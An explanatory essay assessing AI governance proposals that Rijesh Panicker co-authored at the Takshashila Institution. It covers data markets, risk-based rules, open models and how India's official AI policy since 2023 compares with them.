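# Rijesh Panicker's proposals for governing artificial intelligence in India

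## Who Rijesh Panicker is and the policy debate in India

Rijesh Panicker is a Fellow in the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme of the Takshashila Institution, an independent centre for public policy research and teaching in Bengaluru. He works on artificial intelligence (AI), though it is probably not his main subject. His staff profile, the Takshashila Institution's *Rijesh Panicker*, lists his field as quantum technologies and their geopolitics. It also mentions an interest in open-source technology, meaning software and designs that anyone may inspect, reuse and change, but does not mention AI. However, he is on the institution's AI team and has signed four texts on AI policy since 2023, each with at least one colleague.

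The Indian government has been working on the same questions. It passed a data protection law in 2023, started a national AI programme in 2024 and published governance guidelines in 2025, so much of what Panicker and co-authors proposed can now be compared with an official decision.

### Four texts and their authors

*A Pathway to AI Governance* (2024) has the broadest scope. Its five authors are Bharath Reddy, Nitin Pai, Panicker, Satya S. Sahu and Sridhar Krishna. They first published it on 25 November 2023, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Research* page, and issued a second version in June 2024 that includes events as late as that May.

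On 16 April 2025, Reddy and Panicker published *State of AI Governance, 2024*, a comparative survey written with Krishna, Arindam Goswami, Anwesha Sen and Adya Madhavan. It scored the United States, the European Union, China and India from 0 to 10 on five criteria, examined how eight companies regulate themselves, and closed with predictions for the coming year.

A month later, on 20 May 2025, Reddy, Panicker, Pranay Kotasthane and Ashwin Prasad responded to the Trump administration's recent withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Framework. This Biden-era rule would have sorted countries into three groups for the purchase of advanced AI chips, with India in the middle group. *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* welcomed the repeal as good for India's strategic autonomy, which is a country's ability to act without depending on a supplier or state that could cut it off.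 The Takshashila Institution's *Blogs* page carries the post under the label "individual standpoints".

The latest text is "Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion", by Reddy and Panicker, dated 30 September 2026 on the Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page. "Diffusion" here means the spread of AI use through an economy and does not refer to the American rule. Takshashila's lists include no AI text by Panicker alone.

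Because Panicker wrote these papers jointly, they are limited evidence of his own opinions. His signature on a joint policy paper is decent evidence of assent, since someone who thought the main recommendations wrong would normally ask for changes or withdraw his name. A reader may therefore assume that Panicker could accept the central claims of each paper when it was published, but anything more specific is guesswork. The papers do not indicate who wrote which part. The Pathway paper lists names alphabetically by first name, so their order does not show who contributed most. The later three list Reddy first and Panicker second, which may or may not reflect a division of labour.

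In February 2024, Reddy (2024) opened a solo article in *Building the Yard* with almost the same words as the summary of the Pathway paper, including the phrase "immense potential to enhance human capabilities and drive growth in several industries". Reddy may have drafted those lines originally or may have reused a passage that five people had worked on, so nobody can safely credit the lines to Panicker.

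The other case is a change of view on sovereign computing resources, meaning chips and data centres under national control. In the Pathway paper, Panicker and his co-authors wanted India to create them. In a May 2025 post, Panicker and his co-authors wrote that the government's emphasis on buying chips for this purpose "warrants reconsideration". Only Reddy and Panicker signed both the paper and the post. Panicker may have changed his mind once the American rule had gone, or the new co-authors' view may have prevailed.

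His colleagues also publish a good deal without him. He did not co-write "State of AI Governance, 2025" (February 2026), Shambhavi Naik and Reddy's paper on AI in healthcare (May 2025), or Goswami's newspaper columns on AI regulation and chips. These works come from the same institution but are not evidence of Panicker's views.

### The AI supply chain and who owns it

In the Pathway paper, Reddy and colleagues base their analysis on four stages in how companies make AI: data, computation, model and application. Companies use data and computation to train a model, and developers then build applications on it. Computation, or compute, means the chips, servers and data centres that do the calculating. Running a finished model for users, which engineers call inference, also requires chips, though often cheaper and more varied ones. The four stages apply both to narrow systems built for one purpose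 and to general-purpose AI models, which people can adapt to many tasks that the builders did not specifically design for.

Having separated the stages, the authors ask who owns them, and they describe three patterns.

Google is their example of full integration. It designs chips, rents out computing power through its cloud business, holds both public and proprietary data, trains its own models, and puts them into products for the web and Android phones. Amazon is a variant, since it also has the whole chain but offers other firms' models alongside its own through its Bedrock service.

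In a partly integrated chain, separate companies tie some of the stages tightly together. Microsoft and OpenAI were an example in 2023, when OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud and no other cloud offered them. The two companies have since loosened the arrangement, so the example illustrates partial integration better than it describes today's market.

In the disaggregated pattern, data, compute and models come from different parties with no close partnership between them. Universities and open-source developers tend to work this way. The paper's example is Nvidia's plan to rent out its AI supercomputer through Oracle, Google and Microsoft, which is a weak choice because the paper uses two of those three companies to illustrate integration in the other patterns. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries built together, appears later in the paper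 and would have been a better example.

Ownership matters because a company that controls several stages can use its position in one to gain an advantage in another. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts a vast amount of programmers' code and could draw on it to build its coding assistant, Copilot. A newcomer with equally good engineers would lack that code. Cloud companies may also compete with their own customers. This risk is especially serious in India, where Reddy and colleagues find that most of the AI industry works at the application stage, runs on foreign clouds and depends heavily on models from firms such as Google and Microsoft. Indian companies in that position buy their main inputs from firms that can launch rival products.

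From this the paper concludes that government should act mainly on the earlier stages, and this conclusion shapes the rest of its argument. It reasons that a competitive market is likely to serve the application stage well once data, compute and models are open to smaller firms. That reasoning holds for price and choice but is much weaker for harm, because a bank with ten credit-scoring models to choose from can still pick a biased one. The paper therefore keeps a separate proposal for risk-based rules on how people use AI.

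The model also fits people in awkwardly, since skilled researchers are needed at every stage but the paper discusses them under models. The figures it cites there suggest that talent may constrain India as much as market power does. India supplies 16% of the world's AI talent by Bain & Company's count, but more than 80% of its top-tier AI researchers leave the country, according to the American think tank MacroPolo. India ranks third in the number of AI papers published, behind the United States and China, but 16th on a measure that accounts for citations. It spends 0.64% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.4% in China. Rules about cloud contracts or data access would not change these figures quickly.

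### National interest before ethics and safety

The authors observe that governance efforts in other countries concentrate on preventing harm, bias and discrimination. They accept that these concerns matter, but start from India's national interest and the problem of governing an industry. They complain that a handful of large companies, and the media stories those companies promote, dominate discussion of AI's risks and crowd out the more immediate policy question of who will control the technology and profit from it.

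Reddy and colleagues are most critical of warnings that AI could threaten human existence, which they discuss in a side note under the heading "AI Hype and Doomerism". Executives of Microsoft and OpenAI had called for an agency to regulate AI and for licences to operate the most powerful systems, and Reddy and colleagues suspect that such rules would protect the leading firms. Their suspicion about motive is reasonable, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models had over 1,000 supporters, many of whom had no commercial lead to defend. The judgement also dates from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do far less.

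In place of a code of ethics the paper offers five values.

The paper puts human flourishing first. It draws on the economists Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, who argue that tasks are hardest for a state when they involve very many transactions, official discretion, high stakes for the individual and some secrecy. Tax collection is the standard example. AI could reduce the first two difficulties and so help a government with limited capacity. But the paper also cites an OECD estimate that 27% of jobs face a high risk of automation, and it calls for AI that extends what workers can do instead of replacing them.

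AI can both help and harm democracy, the second value. Automated administration gives officials fewer chances to extract money from the public, but the same tools make mass surveillance and disinformation cheaper and can carry old prejudices into hiring, credit and policing. Democracy is also in some tension with the hopes about state capacity, because software that takes over an official's discretion can easily make government more secretive.

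For the authors, a stable global order means something close to India's own security, with several suppliers for every building block of AI and no adversary too far ahead in military uses. They want competition, the fourth value, at every stage of the supply chain, and safeguards against early movers who try to write the rules for everyone else. Planetary sustainability covers the electricity and water that large models use.

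Two of these, flourishing and democracy, are ordinarily considered ethical concerns, so the break with ethics is smaller than the framing suggests. The main change is that policy shifts from the behaviour of individual systems towards the structure of the market. The paper does not rank the five, even though they conflict. New data centres in India, for example, would serve strategic autonomy but use scarce water. Tax breaks and preferential procurement for Indian cloud companies, which the paper also recommends, could give India more suppliers or just protect a few favoured ones from competition.

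### Indian policy since 2023

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, three months before the first version of the Pathway paper. The Act gives individuals rights over their personal data, places duties on the organisations that handle it, and relaxes earlier rules on keeping data inside the country. It is separate from the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an older Indian design for sharing data with a person's consent. In April 2025, Reddy and colleagues still described the Act as "not yet implemented".

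The government made its largest commitment in March 2024, when the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with ₹10,371.92 crore (₹103.7 billion, or a little over $1.2 billion) over five years. IndiaAI, a division under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, runs the programme. *Transforming India with AI* (2025), from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists the mission's seven pillars: compute, application development, a platform for datasets, Indian foundation models (large models that others can build on), skills, finance for startups, and "Safe and Trusted AI".

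Four of those pillars correspond to the four stages of the Pathway paper. This is weak evidence that the paper influenced the government, since many analysts divide the industry in much the same way and the paper was only about four months old when the Cabinet decided. The budget shows the government's priorities more clearly. According to *State of AI Governance, 2024*, compute receives $533 million, over two-fifths of the total, the centres meant to develop Indian models $230 million, application development $80 million, and the dataset platform $23 million. Compute therefore gets about 23 times as much as the dataset platform, although Panicker and his co-authors regard data as a stage of equal standing.

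The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, under the Mission's seventh pillar, and invited partner organisations to join it that May. In April 2025, Reddy and colleagues found that India had no comprehensive AI regulation, only draft governance guidelines and guidance for particular sectors such as finance and health. They called India's approach light-touch, meaning that it imposes few binding duties and relies on existing law, standards and industry codes. The final AI Governance Guidelines followed in November 2025. They put innovation ahead of restraint, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

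The debate has since moved towards adoption. On 1 October 2026, a day after Reddy and Panicker's paper on diffusion, the Singapore broadcaster CNA published *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*. Analysts in the report said that India is not yet advancing the frontier of the technology, and that the more immediate concern there is wider use of AI and its consequences.

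## Risk-based rules for AI uses

Panicker and his co-authors want government to act mainly on data, compute and models, but they make an exception for applications. In the Pathway paper, Reddy and colleagues propose a risk-based framework for applications, with stricter rules for uses in which an AI system could do more harm. The risk depends on the kind of system and the sector using it. For example, a language model that drafts advertisements for a shop would need little supervision, but the same model would need a great deal if a hospital used it to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

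The authors recommend something similar to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards. Those in charge would look for risks to privacy, security and ethics, ask developers, users and regulators for regular feedback, and review the rules periodically as the technology and the market change. The aim is to be cautious about high-stakes uses without holding back other uses.

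The proposal is only a few paragraphs long and, unlike the European Union's AI Act, does not list high-risk uses or set penalties. *State of AI Governance, 2024*, by Reddy and colleagues, describes the Act as sorting AI systems into four tiers, from those it bans to those it leaves alone. Systems that control access to public benefits are in the high-risk tier, and companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with larger fines for banned uses. NIST's framework is voluntary. Because the Act and NIST's framework are both "risk-based", the term does not show how much compulsion Panicker and his co-authors want, though their choice of NIST suggests they want little.

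### The NIST framework and a welfare claim

NIST published the framework in January 2023 with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Pathway paper does not explain them, so the following illustration is not from the paper. Suppose an Indian state buys an AI tool to screen claims for a welfare pension and flag suspected fraud.

Governing comes first and continues throughout. The welfare department names an official who is accountable for the tool, trains the staff who will use it, and requires the vendor by contract to share test results. It might also decide not to stop any pension based on the software's output alone.

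Mapping means working out what the tool is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong in that setting. Officials might find that many claimants spell their names differently on different documents, and that the tool flags a mismatch as possible fraud. They would also ask whether a simpler check could work instead.

Measuring quantifies those risks. Suppose the department receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The tool catches 90% of the fraudulent claims, or 1,800, and wrongly flags 5% of the 98,000 honest ones, or 4,900. The vendor could truthfully advertise about 95% accuracy, yet 73% of the claims the tool flags are honest. The department should also measure error rates separately for groups such as migrants and widows, since the average can hide a much higher rate for some groups.

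To manage the risk, the department decides how to respond to these results. It could keep paying while an officer checks each flagged claim, set a deadline for the check, and withdraw the tool if errors exceed a limit. It could also choose not to use the tool at all. The department then uses claimants' complaints when it maps and measures the risk again.

NIST leaves each organisation using its framework to decide how much risk is acceptable. A welfare department under pressure to cut spending may accept 4,900 wrongful flags, and pensioners cannot switch to another provider. Someone outside the department needs to set the limit, but the Pathway paper does not suggest who. Its closing list of open questions includes what governments should consider when they use AI in public administration, which suggests that this part was known to be unfinished.

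The US government is also revising NIST's framework to remove references to fairness and bias, according to Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026) in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, the edition that Panicker did not co-write. If India followed the revised version, it could lose the guidance that matters most in the pension example. An Indian framework similar to the 2023 version would avoid that.

### Licences, capture and the pause letter

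Rules for uses do not settle whether a government should also control the most powerful general-purpose models directly. Reddy and colleagues are sceptical. They first point to the market, where Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta had a big lead in these models and were trying to make it permanent. Executives at two of these firms, Microsoft and OpenAI, also wanted licences. Reddy and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A licence that requires months of expensive testing, for instance, is a minor cost to Microsoft but could shut out a university group or a startup.

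In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause on AI models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter warned of malicious use, lost jobs and a threat to human existence. Reddy and colleagues side with the critics behind the book project *AI Snake Oil*, who held that the letter exaggerated hypothetical dangers and neglected three real ones: people relying too much on inaccurate tools, a few companies gathering too much power, and near-term threats to security. Reddy and colleagues conclude that good governance should deal with the problems that adoption brings and "not fall prey to the narratives peddled by various interest groups".

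The capture argument is stronger against licensing than against the letter. OpenAI had the leading model in 2023, and a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have given its rivals six months to catch up. Even against licensing, capture is mostly a reason to design the system carefully. A government could require licences only for models above a high capability threshold, which would exempt nearly all startups, and could employ its own testers rather than rely on the companies' word. Large companies can also benefit from having no rules.

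Whether the letter exaggerated the danger depends on what models turn out to be able to do, and there is much more evidence about that now than in 2023.

### A dangerous ability that belongs to no sector

Some of this evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Its published evaluations show that this ability has improved quickly.

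Success in a test does not prove that a model could defeat an alert security team. The trend is still a problem for a framework that assesses risk by sector of use, because criminals could use the same model to attack a bank, a hospital or a power company. The Reserve Bank of India can order banks to strengthen their defences, and other regulators can do the same in their own industries, but a banking regulator has no obvious authority over how an American developer tests and releases a model. Criminals will not seek a regulator's approval to use it, either. The practical time to control a model is earlier, when its developer tests it, decides who may have it and sets its safeguards, so at least some rules have to apply at the model stage.

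Developers can also use NIST's framework, and its July 2024 supplement on generative AI lists the possibility that AI could help cyberattackers among the risks to consider. But the framework is voluntary, so it does little about developers who choose to ignore it.

Panicker and his co-authors did count near-term security among the real risks, and they wanted their framework to cover it. The British evaluations support that concern, but the proposal lacked the means to act on it. The evaluations do not settle the argument about human extinction, because skill at hacking is only indirect evidence of that risk.

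### The 2024 comparison of governments and companies

Panicker returned to regulation in *State of AI Governance, 2024*, where Reddy and colleagues scored four governments on transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitical considerations, societal wellbeing, and the state's capacity to govern. The scores are their own judgements, which they acknowledge are partly subjective.

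A high score does not always mean better governance. A government gains credit under geopolitics, for example, for being able to deny AI technology to other countries. The transparency and accountability category includes licensing requirements and penalties, although the Pathway paper was very suspicious of licences. Counting licences as accountability suggests a less hostile view of them, though it does not amount to recommending them.

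They found the EU's measures the most comprehensive on transparency and wellbeing, though its rules also create hurdles for innovators. The United States prioritised the market and its lead over China, and it lost ground on transparency after President Trump revoked an order requiring developers of large models to disclose information. China combined heavy state control with large investment and a strong capacity to enforce its rules. Many companies had adopted principles and safeguards that sometimes went beyond what regulators expected. But the companies reported on these measures in different ways, and it was unclear how much outside scrutiny they received.

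The Reserve Bank of India had appointed a panel on AI in finance, and the Indian Council of Medical Research had issued ethical guidelines for its use in healthcare. The government's draft guidelines proposed a Technical Secretariat to monitor harms, but the authors doubted it would be set up. A year later, Goswami and colleagues found that India still had no comprehensive law on risks such as bias, and that the new official guidelines relied on voluntary adoption and had no dedicated money for enforcement.

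The 2024 edition ended with eleven predictions. Goswami and colleagues later judged that six had come true, four were partly right and one was wrong. The wrong prediction was that companies would underuse the computing power the Indian government was subsidising. The authors had expressed high confidence in four predictions, including the wrong one. Of the other three, two came true and one was partly right. None of the seven predictions made with moderate confidence was wrong. The authors' confidence was not a useful guide to accuracy, though eleven cases are too few to prove much.

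Four of the five people who graded the predictions had also made them, and some of the grades look generous. One prediction was that training-compute thresholds, which the United States and the EU used to decide which models faced extra duties, would become irrelevant as smaller models improved. The EU kept its threshold, and the American one ended because a new president revoked the order behind it, not because smaller models improved. The graders still rated the prediction "partially accurate".

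Reddy and colleagues correctly predicted that the government would concentrate on content it considered harmful to itself or to society, which was the prediction most relevant to Indian regulation. The government later made labels compulsory for AI-generated material. India now has a more specific rule for deepfake videos than for software that wrongly stops a pension.

Neither the Pathway paper nor the 2024 survey designs a regulator, safety institute or liability regime. The survey's pages on India do not mention the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government had announced about eleven weeks earlier. Reddy and Panicker discussed the survey in *State of AI Governance*, a March 2025 episode of the podcast All Things Policy. The episode's description mentions the survey's predictions but no proposal for new institutions or liability rules.

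### The government's Guidelines

The government has since issued its own AI Governance Guidelines. A committee that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology appointed in July 2025 wrote them, and the Press Information Bureau released them that November. Like the Pathway paper, they generally favour regulating applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, but many governments and analysts hold that view.

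The committee sees no need for a separate AI law at this stage, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime cover many harms, but it wants a review to find the gaps. One example is the law against prenatal sex selection, which may need changes because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. The Pathway paper does not say whether its framework would need a new law.

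The committee leaves enforcement to sectoral regulators, with the finance ministry and the Reserve Bank responsible for finance. The Pathway paper is less definite, as it treats the sector as a measure of risk but does not assign enforcement to anyone. The committee's approach suits banking, where the regulator knows the industry and can already punish banks, better than welfare, where a state pension department has no equivalent of the Reserve Bank above it.

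The committee favours a graded system of liability based on what each party does, how much risk it could foresee and how much care it took. If the pension tool wrongly cut off a widow's pension, the vendor might be liable for poor testing and the department for ignoring the warnings. The Pathway paper mentions liability only as something for India to negotiate with foreign cloud providers. The committee's system is still a recommendation, and the Press Information Bureau acknowledged in February 2026 that it was still unclear how developers, deployers and users should share liability. The committee also notes, without quite endorsing it, a Reserve Bank panel's advice to tolerate first-time or one-off errors in finance, but a single software error can affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

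In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that the Guidelines do not permit unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems, but also that they create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). Without these, it is hard to accept that deployment is restricted. The committee had also recommended only that India develop a way to classify risks, so there was not yet an official list of high-risk systems to restrict.

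Such a list may come from the AI Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body the government formed on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). Its tasks include sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. This is close to what Panicker and his co-authors had in mind. However, the group has no members from the Reserve Bank, the securities and telecom regulators, the competition commission or the Data Protection Board, although the Guidelines depend on such bodies for enforcement.

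The IndiaAI Safety Institute has a hub-and-spoke design, with a central office coordinating research by universities and other partners. The Press Information Bureau lists the institute's work as research, draft standards, testing methods and technical advice to regulators and industry. Spreading the work out makes sense in a country with few top AI researchers in any one place, but it may be less suitable for tests like the British ones, which need secure facilities and early access to unreleased models. Since the Guidelines create no compulsory audits, the institute would probably have to rely on developers to grant that access voluntarily.

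### AI as a complex adaptive system

A rival Indian proposal is based on the view that nobody can reliably rank AI risks in advance. Sanjeev Sanyal, Pranav Sharma and Chirag Dudani (2024) made this argument in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper of the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister. A complex adaptive system has many parts that react to one another, as traders do in a stock market, so a small change can have large, unforeseen effects. If AI behaves like this, a regulator's decision to classify a system as low-risk today may look badly wrong next year.

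They therefore want safeguards that work even when the forecast is wrong. Partitions between AI systems would stop a fault in one from spreading to others. People would be able to override the systems manually and would have to authorise critical actions. Developers would open their core algorithms to outside audit and know beforehand who is liable if something goes wrong. A specialised regulator would oversee all this and keep a national register of algorithms.

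The British evaluations provide some support for their main premise. If a model's abilities can grow so quickly, an assessment of its risks soon goes out of date. The proposal also addresses the questions about regulators and liability that the Pathway paper does not answer. Its weakness is that partitions and overrides work best against accidents. A criminal with a copy of a capable model will not install an override, although partitions inside a bank's network would limit the damage. A single powerful regulator would also give large companies an obvious target for the lobbying that Panicker and his co-authors fear.

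The Press Information Bureau's text of the Guidelines recommends some similar safeguards, including human oversight in critical sectors and circuit breakers where software acts too fast for people to supervise, as in high-speed trading. It does not include a specialised regulator with enforcement powers.

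## Data ownership, public datasets and open models

Risk-based rules deal with the last stage of the AI supply chain. Reddy and colleagues propose a much bigger change for the first stage, data. They hold that people own the data they generate when they use digital services, and that companies should need their explicit permission to acquire, use or sell it. Most people hand over this data in return for free email, video or social media, and the companies keep it out of rivals' reach. Reddy and colleagues borrow a comparison of this arrangement to an extreme monopsony, a market with a single buyer, in which the sellers do not know that their goods have value.

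They want a data market instead. They admit it would change business models well beyond AI, and offer it as an alternative to the status quo rather than a finished plan.

### How the market would work

Each person would decide which companies, if any, may use their data, and how. They could also move it from one service to another (portability), so nobody would have to stay with a poor service to keep their history. The market would record where each dataset came from and which AI models were trained on it.

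To make access to data fair, a firm could get a user's consent to combine their data from telecom operators, streaming services and other sources into one profile. Governments and large companies could also publish their own datasets. A combined profile would help a new company but also reveal more about the user than any one company knows today.

The authors suggest collective ownership for data that describes interactions between people and belongs to no single one of them. Their example is New York City, which requires ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft to disclose the date, time and place of pickups and drop-offs so that the city can study traffic. This is an odd example for a market, because the disclosure is compulsory, passengers do not consent individually and nobody pays them. Compulsory disclosure is probably better for traffic planning, since data from consenting passengers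 alone would have gaps.

The authors also object that users cannot earn money from their data, but they do not explain who would set prices in the new market or how users would be paid.

### A fitness tracker and a clinic

DEPA is their model for consent. Its first use is the Account Aggregator framework, which lets customers share their financial records between banks, insurers and mutual fund companies. *DEPA Private Inferencing*, by the Indian software-industry think tank iSPIRT, divides participants into those who hold a citizen's data and those who need it to provide a service.

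Reddy and colleagues ask whether DEPA could unlock health data too, and they mention a person who sends fitness tracker data to a healthcare provider for a personal health plan. If health data followed the financial pattern, Meena's clinic might use an intermediary to ask her tracker company for the last three months of her heart rate and sleep records, stating what it wants them for and how long it will keep them. Meena would see the request on her phone and approve or refuse it. If she approved, the clinic would receive a copy of those records, and its software would use them to draw up her plan. The clinic would not receive her location history, because it did not ask for it.

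The tracker company still has its copy of the data and can keep using it. The authors concede that DEPA does not restrict firms' existing data practices. DEPA therefore gives Meena a way to share her data but not an owner's usual power to stop others from using it. Only the law could require companies to get her permission.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people some control over their data. Companies generally need a person's consent to use it, and the person can withdraw that consent. People can ask what data a company holds on them, demand that it correct or erase the data, and complain if it does not. The Act also provides for consent managers, intermediaries much like the one in Meena's case. But it does not make data anyone's property, and it gives no right to portability, so it would not oblige the tracker company to send Meena's records to the clinic. It permits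 some uses without consent, and it does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, such as open social media posts, which AI developers collect in bulk. Reddy and colleagues overstate what the Act does when they write that laws like this one increasingly recognise users' ownership rights.

### Training data and small developers

Reddy and colleagues also concede that DEPA suits inference, such as running the clinic's software on Meena's records, but not training AI models. In the November 2023 version of the paper, they did not mention this limit and promised that users could opt out of having their data used for training. They dropped the promise in the 2024 version.

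They do not explain the limit, but Meena's case suggests a reason. Her plan needs one person's records for one purpose, while a model that predicts heart disease might need records from a million people. Many would ignore a request for consent, and those who agreed might differ in health from those who did not. If Meena withdrew her consent, the clinic could delete her file, but a developer could not easily remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

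This undercuts much of the claim that a data market would help small developers compete. A startup that already has a working model could use DEPA to serve customers whose records a larger rival holds. That has some value in India, where most AI companies build applications. But the startup could not use DEPA to gather the data for its own model. Google could also ask for Meena's records, and it already has far more users to ask than a startup does.

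Large firms also have advantages unrelated to consent. Reddy and colleagues point out that website owners want their sites to appear in search results, so they are less likely to restrict the programs Google and Microsoft use to collect web pages. They also cite estimates that developers will have used up high-quality text, such as books and academic papers, by 2027, which would make private data even more valuable.

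The government has since tried to remove the limit on training. On 31 October 2026 the IT ministry launched a handbook that combines contracts, controlled computing environments and privacy safeguards, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). Under this version of DEPA, developers train models where the data is held, as the think tank iSPIRT explains in *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*. A hospital, for instance, could keep its scans while a startup trained a model on them inside a "clean room", an isolated computing environment.

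A small developer would gain more from this than from the original DEPA, but the institutions that hold the data keep control of it. The startup needs the hospital's agreement, and the hospital may prefer to work with Google. Patients may still have to consent under the 2023 Act, but the main agreement is between institutions. This departs from the principle Panicker and his co-authors started with, that the individual decides.

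### Copyright

Much training data consists of copyrighted books, pictures and code rather than personal data. Reddy and colleagues explain the American doctrine of fair use, under which courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied and the effect on its market. American courts allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine that shows readers only a few pages.

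The authors then describe lawsuits over generative AI, including those by the photography firm Getty Images and by novelists. They reason that if the plaintiffs won, developers would have less data or would pay more for it, which would hurt a startup more than a company with large stores of its own data. Powerful middlemen might also bundle licences and pay the creators too little.

The point about cost is reasonable, but it fits badly with the data market. The authors want a company to get permission before it uses someone's browsing history, yet they treat the need for permission to use a novel mainly as a barrier to competition. They also discuss only American copyright law, which the Indian government cannot change.

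### Public datasets

For the government's own data, the authors propose the principle of "public money, public data", meaning that people should be able to use datasets their taxes paid for. They suggest opening the archives of Doordarshan and All India Radio, the public television and radio broadcasters, whose recordings in many languages could improve AI language tools. They also want large sets of labelled medical images that represent the Indian population, because race, gender and lifestyle affect a person's risk of disease.

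The archives may be harder to open than the principle implies, since musicians, writers and film producers may hold rights in what the broadcasters transmitted. The archives would also be of little help with languages that were seldom broadcast. Amitabh Nag, chief executive of the government's language-AI programme, Bhashini, said in December 2026 that the programme had no digital data for many Indian languages when it started. Bhashini sent people into the field to talk about pictures and translate what they said, according to Prokerala's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026).

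Reddy and colleagues propose a single body, not tied to any sector and staffed by data scientists and cybersecurity experts, to organise government data. It would plan how departments collect and format data, and it would audit them and enforce standards. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, officials needed healthcare, vaccination and contact-tracing data in the same form and in real time.

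Participants in a roundtable on the paper liked the idea of opening public data but saw several obstacles. Data holders and prospective users would first have to agree on what to record and in how much detail. Cleaning the data takes a lot of work, departments would need trained staff, and someone would have to hold them to the rules. Participants also said India should collect data for particular purposes, because health applications rely on American and British datasets that may not suit Indian patients. The proposed body would help with standards and accountability but would not pay for the cleaning, and the paper gives no budget.

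The 2024 version limits the body to non-personal data and to anonymised personal data that poses minimal risk to privacy, a limit the 2023 version lacked. But people can still be identified after their names are removed. Suppose a hospital dataset gives each patient's sex, date of birth and postal area, and 30,000 people live in that area. Two sexes and seventy years of birth dates make about 51,000 combinations. If birth dates were evenly spread, more than half of the residents would have a combination that no one else in the area shared, and anyone who knew a neighbour's date of birth could probably look up their diagnosis.

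The hospital could publish only the year of birth and the district, but the data would then be less useful for research. The body could handle personal data only after anonymisation, so the department that holds the original records would apparently have to decide how much detail to remove before release. That department may have no expert on anonymisation.

### AIKosh

The government's closest equivalent is AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's platform for datasets and models. It opened in March 2025 with about 300 datasets. Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data* lists 13,970 datasets, 329 models and 26,951 registered users on 2 August 2026. Later that month it had over 15,000 datasets, according to SuperKalam's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026).

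Between December 2025 and early August 2026, the number of datasets on AIKosh rose about 2.5 times, while downloads rose only about 2.1 times. The 55,706 downloads amount to roughly four for each dataset or model. Sachdeva credits AIKosh with supplying data for language models by two Indian developers, Sarvam AI and BharatGen, but notes that the ministry set no targets and that there are no figures on how useful the datasets have been.

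AIKosh does more for access than for enforcement. Contributors can open a dataset to everyone, make it visible but require their approval for each download, or keep it private. AIKosh's rules require an administrator at the contributing organisation and another at the platform to verify every upload. These administrators can reject a bad dataset, but the rules list no power to audit a ministry or make it release one. Panicker and his co-authors wanted the body they proposed to have audit powers.

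The government's other data projects include the National Data and Analytics Platform, which draws on 52 ministries, according to Lokmat Times. In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government was considering a pilot of single-sector data trusts at IIT Hyderabad, an engineering institute, according to Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). A health trust would probably understand medical records better than one central body could. But without common standards, India could get more of the isolated databases that the authors wanted to connect.

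### Grants for open-source AI

At the model stage, Reddy and colleagues want governments to give regular grants to important open-source AI projects, whether Indian or foreign. A government that supports an existing project does not have to pay for the same work again. In 2023 they wrote that the benefits "would greatly outweigh the costs", but in 2024 they wrote only that the benefits could justify the investment. The later wording is safer because neither version estimates the costs or the benefits. One way to choose projects, suggested by the roundtable, is to fund open models where people need a service but cannot afford it, such as screening for oral cancer.

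Companies use the word "open" loosely, so the authors adopt a scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman with six levels of access:

- **Fully closed:** only the developer can use the model.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps.
- **Hosted:** the public uses it through the developer's own service.
- **Cloud-based or API:** programmers connect their software to a model that stays on someone else's servers.
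- **Downloadable:** users can run a copy on their own machines.
- **Fully open:** outsiders can also examine how the developers built it and try to reproduce it.

BLOOM is fully open and Meta's LLaMA is downloadable. Researchers need full openness to reproduce results and to avoid depending on a company's decisions, but the authors expect hosted, API or downloadable models to be enough for most applications. The difference between an API and a download matters a great deal for strategic autonomy, because a Bengaluru startup that relies on an API could lose its product if the supplier cut off access, whereas one with a downloaded copy could keep operating.

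The authors also caution that controls against misuse are harder to enforce on fully open models. The same is true of downloadable models, since users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot recall the copies. This problem looks more serious than it did in 2024 because of the British evaluations of hacking ability, but the authors attach no safety conditions, such as testing before release, to their proposed grants.

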